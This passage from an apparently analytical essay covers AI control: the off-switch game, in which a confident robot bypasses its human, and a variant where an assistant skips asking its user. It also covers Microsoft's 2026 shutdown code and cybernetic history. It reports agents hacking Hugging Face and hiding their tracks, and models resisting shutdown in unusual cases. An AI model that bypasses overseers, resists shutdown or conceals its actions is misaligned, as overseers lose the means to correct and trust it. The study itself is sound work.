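The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. In the last column below, she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

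| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Even a robot that is certain loses nothing by waiting for a perfect human's decision, but one that is more than about 95 per cent confident does better to bypass the human who errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which the human seldom errs when much is at stake, but a robot can still do better by bypassing her.

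Sometimes bypassing the human is right. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

People most need the switch when a robot is confident and wrong, but its confidence can lead it to act without waiting for them. Suppose it puts the chance that an action is good at 99 per cent when the true figure is 60. It will act at once and lose 2 on average, although waiting for the fallible human would have gained 4.6.

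Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything, because a robot with no idea of what people want cannot choose a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty reduces its value to its users, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They wanted the uncertainty to be accurate, which is hard to achieve when a machine's preferences come from training.

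The model also leaves out the difficulty that worried Wiener most. Its robot waits as long as the human needs, so she can never be too late. A safe system needs a machine with a reason to leave its switch alone, which the game addresses, and a person who will use the switch in time, which is the problem in the bottle factory. The game further assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human, and that her decision is its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and only then decide.

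### When each side knows something different

Later researchers relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that this depends on only five statistics. Others showed that the main result holds only if asking the human has no drawback. If asking takes up her time, a fairly confident robot may reasonably not ask.

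The most interesting extension drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that is about to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

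| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This averages (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 over all four cases. The assistant can do better by running old code at once and asking only about new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues showed that no other pair of policies does as well.

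The user here makes no mistakes and the assistant shares her goals exactly, yet it still bypasses her half the time. This is close to the paradox of the clever slave. The assistant is useful partly because it knows something she does not, and that knowledge also gives it a reason not to ask her.

Now suppose the assistant can tell her which code it has. She can then allow the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. The assistant can always leave the decision to her, so one bit of honest communication removes the conflict. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, can mean that the machine defers less under the best policy. If she knows everything relevant that the machine knows, it can always defer without lowering the average payoff. If she knows less,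 this isn't guaranteed.

When deferring to the user reduces value, a designer may decide to accept the loss. In the example, an assistant that must always ask produces 0.75 less value on average, but the user keeps the final decision.

### Promises about stopping AI in 2026

Microsoft proposed a rule of this kind in September 2026, in a draft code of conduct for its own AI. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the AI never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure even if it completes its task. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) describes the code as a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027.

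In the off-switch game, a robot that is 99 per cent confident bypasses a human who errs one time in ten. Microsoft's rule would make the robot defer to the human, lowering the expected payoff from 9.7 to 8.9. Even judged by expected payoff, the rule is worth having if robots that report 99 per cent confidence are right less than about 95 per cent of the time. It also doesn't require anyone to get the robot's uncertainty exactly right.

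However, writing the rule down does not make it a constraint in Wiener's sense. Microsoft plans to train its models on the code after six weeks of public comment, but training may produce only a strong preference for allowing shutdown. A model might then allow shutdown in every ordinary case and still resist in an unusual one. Microsoft will have to test how close its models come to never resisting.

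The draft would also require Microsoft's AI to communicate in ways that people can understand. This addresses the other part of the problem, since an operator who cannot follow what a machine is doing is like the patient with ataxia. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the matter had become urgent after roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. BNN Bloomberg adds that the agents sometimes tried to cover their tracks, which would have made it take longer for people to learn that they needed to stop the agents.

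Microsoft's draft says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic's equivalent document says the company is deeply uncertain about whether its model Claude has moral status. If Microsoft is right, nobody is being cruel to its models, which answers Wiener's first complaint about slavery. But his complaint that obedience conflicts with intelligence still applies, whether or not the machine can suffer.

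In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a brake that does not rely on the model's cooperation. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he set out seven rules for companies that use AI and advised them to "trust the model the least". He said they should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that he advised them not to simply rely on the assurances of the companies that make the models.

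Stopping in the middle of a task is safe only if the half-finished work is safe. Suppose a model is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database. If it deletes all the old records before writing the new ones, a stop at the wrong moment could lose every record. Someone can stop it at any point without losing data if it copies and checks every record before deleting any. Planning for an emergency stop therefore restricts how the model can work, and companies have to settle those restrictions before the task begins.

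Disclosure and independent checks would give governments something like the factory owner's stock reports, so their value depends partly on how quickly they arrive. If an independent check takes three months and developers release a new model once a year, the results describe the model people are using. Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. If an AI system produced an improved version of itself every month, the results of the same check would be three versions old when they arrived, and the factory owner's corrections began to make matters worse when the reports were that old.

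## Whether later work on AI control inherited these ideas or found them again

The off-switch game deals with a problem that Wiener described in 1960, but the Berkeley researchers who devised it started from a remark by Alan Turing. Similarity between two texts does not show where the later one got its ideas. The later writer may have cited the earlier one, known him, or had the same idea independently. Citation is the best evidence of influence, though a writer can also find a predecessor after doing the work and then cite him. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote in a book review that survives in his files that "actual influences depend on what is actually read" (McCarthy (1989), *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*).

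### Butler's machines in Turing and Wiener

The English novelist Samuel Butler read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand in 1859. Taylor and Dorin record that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines, which he saw improving very quickly, and asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as masters of the earth. He called for "war to the death", meaning that people should destroy every machine of every sort. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the letter. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler described a country that had done much the same.

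We know Turing drew on Butler because he cited him. His mother remembered that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon*, and he listed its chapters on machines among the references to his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In a talk the following year, he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and named Butler's novel as the model. His other 1951 talk contains the remark about turning off the power. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the rest of that sentence, in which Turing says that even if we could keep the machines subservient, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He was thinking more about human pride than about methods of control. Historians disagree about how serious he was, and some read these talks as satire on intellectuals who feared for their position.

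Wiener also cited Butler. According to Freethink, he began his 1960 article by noting that Butler's predictions had not come true, then argued that more efficient machines were bringing "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" nearer. Their shared reading of Butler explains part of the likeness between Turing and Wiener, even if neither borrowed from the other. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) dates a meeting between the two to the spring of 1947 and a letter from Turing to Ashby to about November 1946. This is evidence of personal contact, but it does not show that they discussed whether machines would take control.

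Turing and Wiener mainly took from Butler a picture of machines as a species that outgrows its makers. Butler's machines win by evolving, while people come to depend on them. Wiener's argument about a machine that pursues a badly chosen purpose too fast for anyone to stop it came from his own work on games and feedback.

### Good's docile machine

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. After the war, he, Turing and Ashby all belonged to the Ratio Club, a small British group that discussed brains and machines. Husbands and colleagues say most of its meetings took place between September 1949 and July 1953, so Turing and Good were both members when Turing gave his 1951 talks.

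Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, pointed out that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design a better one. He thought this would cause an "explosion" that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

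Good's condition is odd because it relies on the machine for advice about controlling the machine. A machine that is already docile may give advice that keeps it and its successors docile, but nobody should trust the advice of one that isn't. People therefore still have to make the first such machine docile without its help, or at least find a way to check its advice.

Good could not have taken his 1959 remark from Wiener's article of May 1960, although Wiener had been publishing warnings about machines that follow instructions literally since 1950. In his 1965 paper, drafted in 1963 and amended in 1964, Good called it curious that people made his point "so seldom outside of science fiction". By then Wiener and Samuel had already argued about the control of machines in a leading scientific journal. Good may have missed the exchange, or he may have thought that runaway self-improvement was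 a separate matter, which it largely is. Good's personal contact with Turing supports a link between their ideas, but the only connection shown here between Good's ideas and Wiener's is that they are similar.

Later writers on AI risk cite Good. Vernor Vinge quoted him at length in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with Good's proposal. Wilks also traces the idea of superintelligence to Good and Turing.

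Later writers have not always quoted Good in full. According to an extract on the website Gizmodo, people who quote his best-known paragraph almost always leave out the condition about docility. They also leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He put the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom somebody had valued at £100 billion, but added that "the sign is uncertain".

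### Choosing a name to avoid Wiener

McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" for a summer research project at Dartmouth College in 1956. More than 30 years later, McCarthy wrote that one reason for the name was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cyberneticists were wrong to concentrate on analog feedback, in which continuously varying quantities such as voltages correct one another. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

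This is good evidence of what McCarthy remembered about his own motives, but weaker evidence about the whole field. He reports that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, knew both Wiener and von Neumann but said that neither had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas. Minsky did acknowledge the influence of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who belonged to Wiener's circle and had published a mathematical model of nerve cells in 1943. Husbands and colleagues add that Oliver Selfridge, who had studied with Wiener, helped McCarthy and Minsky establish AI, and that some of his work influenced Newell and Simon. So the break with cybernetics was less complete than the new name suggested. But Selfridge chiefly passed on work on how machines recognise patterns, rather than Wiener's warnings about their purposes.

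McCarthy also argued that Wiener, Ashby, McCulloch and even von Neumann had not seen that the way to make machines intelligent was to program computers rather than build special devices. Turing had made this point in 1950. But when McCarthy asked a panel of AI pioneers in about 1979 who had read Turing's paper early in their work, nobody had. They had rediscovered the idea on their own, only a few years after Turing published it.

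### Why cybernetics declined

Wiener and von Neumann stopped attending the Macy conferences by 1951, the conferences ended in 1953, and the Ratio Club met for the last time in 1958. Malapi-Nelson reviews the usual explanations before offering his own, which appears in the last row here:

| Proposed cause | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI took the money | Military agencies paid for programs that proved theorems and played chess; in 1969 Minsky and Papert published an attack on simple neural networks | The Macy conferences had ended long before 1969, and the British group never had official government funding |
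| Too many disciplines | Some social scientists could not follow the technical talk, and some physical scientists found the shared language vague | Many members valued the mixture |
| Cold War suspicion | Wiener refused military work and stayed close to Soviet scientists | McCulloch's laboratory still had ample money and military ties |
| A personal quarrel | In 1951 Wiener broke with McCulloch and Pitts, apparently because of a false accusation, and Pitts burned his research | The British group was not involved and faded too |
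| Flaws in the theory | Ashby stretched the idea of a machine too far, and von Neumann came to doubt that simple neural networks could explain the brain | Feedback and information theory did not depend on either idea |

Each explanation covers only part of the decline. The quarrel badly damaged the American group, and Pitts never recovered from it. Competition for funds came later and explains why students of computing in the 1960s learned AI instead of cybernetics. McCarthy's account supports the funding explanation. He recalls that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had new money just when the AI researchers were ready to ask for it, and that the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued for spending some of it on them.

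Success may also have contributed. Malapi-Nelson cites a suggestion that Ratio Club members lost interest partly because cybernetics had become mainstream by the early 1950s and no longer felt like a discovery. Parts of it, such as information theory, became separate subjects that specialists could work on without calling their work cybernetics.

Feedback control did especially well in engineering. Engineers could use its mathematics to steady a gun or a chemical plant without believing that it also explained brains and societies, and they could soon see whether it worked. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) observes in its history of machine intelligence that people now often think cybernetics is mainly about feedback control, the area of Wiener's most significant technical work. According to the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026), control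 theory has since also helped explain how deep neural networks behave during training.

Husbands and colleagues describe how neural networks returned to the centre of AI from the late 1980s. The basic technique behind today's language models therefore comes more from McCulloch and Pitts than from the symbol-manipulating programs that McCarthy favoured. But researchers can use that technique without having read what friends of McCulloch and Pitts wrote about its dangers.

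### How readers came back to Wiener

In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener to describe "the ultimate machine age", but it never printed the essay he wrote. Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener* records that the essay stayed in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until December 2012, when Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it. In a passage that Freethink quotes, Wiener predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". Later researchers who made the same point before 2012 could hardly have taken it from this essay, though they could have found the idea in his books.

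Wiener's 1960 article had been in print all along, but a contributor to an online forum about AI risk found it striking enough to post extracts. The post compared his passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice with Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how hard it is to state a wish completely. It compared other passages with a debate about whether people would build AI as a passive tool or as an agent that acts by itself. These comparisons show only that the ideas are similar. The post also suggests that Wiener was not a standard reference on the forum, since people seldom remark on overlap with a source everybody already uses.

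By 2019, Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, was using Wiener directly. In *Human Compatible*, published that year, he quotes the sentence about "the purpose put into the machine" as an early statement of what is wrong with building machines to pursue fixed objectives. The book is widely read and probably introduced many people to Wiener's article. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, quotes the same passage at length and lists Russell's book among the seminal texts on the problem. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites both Wiener's article and one of Turing's 1951 talks.

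These citations make Wiener part of the literature on AI risk, but they are not evidence that he started it. Freethink writes that his concerns have "no doubt influenced" present ones but gives no evidence. The documented line of influence from Turing through Good to Vinge and Yudkowsky does not depend on him. Ashby's good regulator theorem is a clearer case of inheritance than Wiener's warnings, because alignment researchers have disputed and repaired the theorem itself. Researchers in a current programme called AI control plan for models that may work against their operators. This resembles preparing for Wiener's Manichaean devil, but the resemblance does not prove that they got the idea from him.

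### New uses of cybernetics

Several works from 2026 borrow from cybernetics openly, so the only doubt about them is how much they gain by it. The most ambitious begins with a definition. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people write about losing control without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

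- someone must be able to set goals and change them;
- a loop of sensing, deciding and acting must work;
- the system must have enough variety, in Ashby's sense, to cope with disturbances;
- the goals of its parts must agree well enough with one another and with the main goal.

Under this definition, people can lose control even when no machine gains it. One example from Chin and colleagues is a court flooded with fake evidence made by AI. Suppose that a court can examine 50 disputed recordings a month, and the number it receives rises from 40 to 200. It must then leave 150 unexamined each month, although nobody has defied the judge and the AI that made the recordings has no goals of its own. A definition that covered only people's ability to restrain an AI system would miss this loss. But the new definition is very broad. A farmer whose crops fail in a drought also loses control in this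 sense, so the definition alone does little to explain the special difficulty of a machine that resists correction.

A more practical proposal concerns AI agents that work through thousands of steps and may drift from their original task as error messages and partial results pile up. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat this drift as a failure of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other essential variables within limits. They recommend two loops, like those of Ashby's homeostat. The fast loop regularly reminds the model of the original task and checks for drift. If that keeps failing, the slow loop revises the goal, breaks it into new parts or asks a human.

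Ashby's homeostat registered failure when a magnet swung about 45 degrees, but there is no equally simple measure of how far an agent has moved from what its user meant. The slow loop is also risky because an agent allowed to revise a goal it keeps missing could settle on an easier one, much as Wiener said that a machine built to avoid breakdown would look for purposes it could fulfil. Of the options in the slow loop, only asking a human leaves the decision to change the goal with the user.

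*The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) goes further, using Ashby's law to argue that control has to be part of a model's own workings. It reasons that a harness, the software around a model that checks and limits what the model does, has too little variety to regulate the model, because it can observe only outputs and has few ways to intervene. The law does not force this conclusion, because a harness can block any action with a single response, like the overseers with 10,000 actions to check. And a model that regulates itself well may be regulating itself towards the wrong goal, like the heating system with the jammed dial.

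*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) draws a more reassuring lesson from a later branch of cybernetics. Living things have to maintain themselves against constant disturbance, a process called autopoiesis, and evolution has given them values that serve this end. Language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that the real challenge is to make sure that models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned, rather than to prevent rogue AI. He may be right that a language model has no drive to survive, but that removes only one source of danger. The robot in the off-switch game has no such drive either, and it may still bypass its user when it is confident that it knows best.

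In the 1960s and 1970s, Heinz von Foerster and others developed second-order cybernetics, which counts observers as part of the system they study. The thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses it to examine tests of AI models. A test of common sense may contain assumptions peculiar to the United States, and developers who train a model to pass it will build those assumptions into the model. Wiener told people to check the purpose they put into a machine, and this approach usefully extends that check to the purpose they put into the test. It does not settle whose assumptions should replace the old ones.

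### The objection from hindsight

A sceptic can say that Wiener and his circle look prophetic only because later readers quoted the forecasts that seemed right. If a writer makes 40 loose forecasts, each with one chance in ten of seeming right 60 years later, on average four will seem right, and an admirer can quote only those four. Wiener made plenty of forecasts. Freethink points out that in 1949 he also predicted factories substantially without employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Factories did automate, but the mass unemployment he expected did not follow in the decades after. Freethink compares him to Butler, whose prophecies had also failed, and suggests that each generation of alarmists says that this time is different.

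The technology has changed as well. Wiener knew of a checkers program that used 16 adjustable weights at a time, and had never seen a machine that could hold a conversation. Readers today who see language models in his remarks about learning machines are supplying much of that meaning themselves.

These objections are strong against general prophecies such as "Machines will take control", which gives no date or mechanism, so almost any trouble with computers could seem to confirm it. The objections are much weaker against Wiener's war game, which shows step by step how a machine can win on points while losing what its owners care about. That argument does not depend on when such a machine will exist or whether it is built from relays or neural networks. Samuel thought Wiener's article worth refuting in print the same year, so later readers did not invent its importance.

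Some predictions in Good's 1965 paper held up better than others. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language with ease. This describes today's leading models well. He also suggested putting a tiny radio transmitter in each artificial neuron, so that two neurons could connect by tuning to the same frequency. A reader in 1965 could not easily have told which of these suggestions to take seriously.
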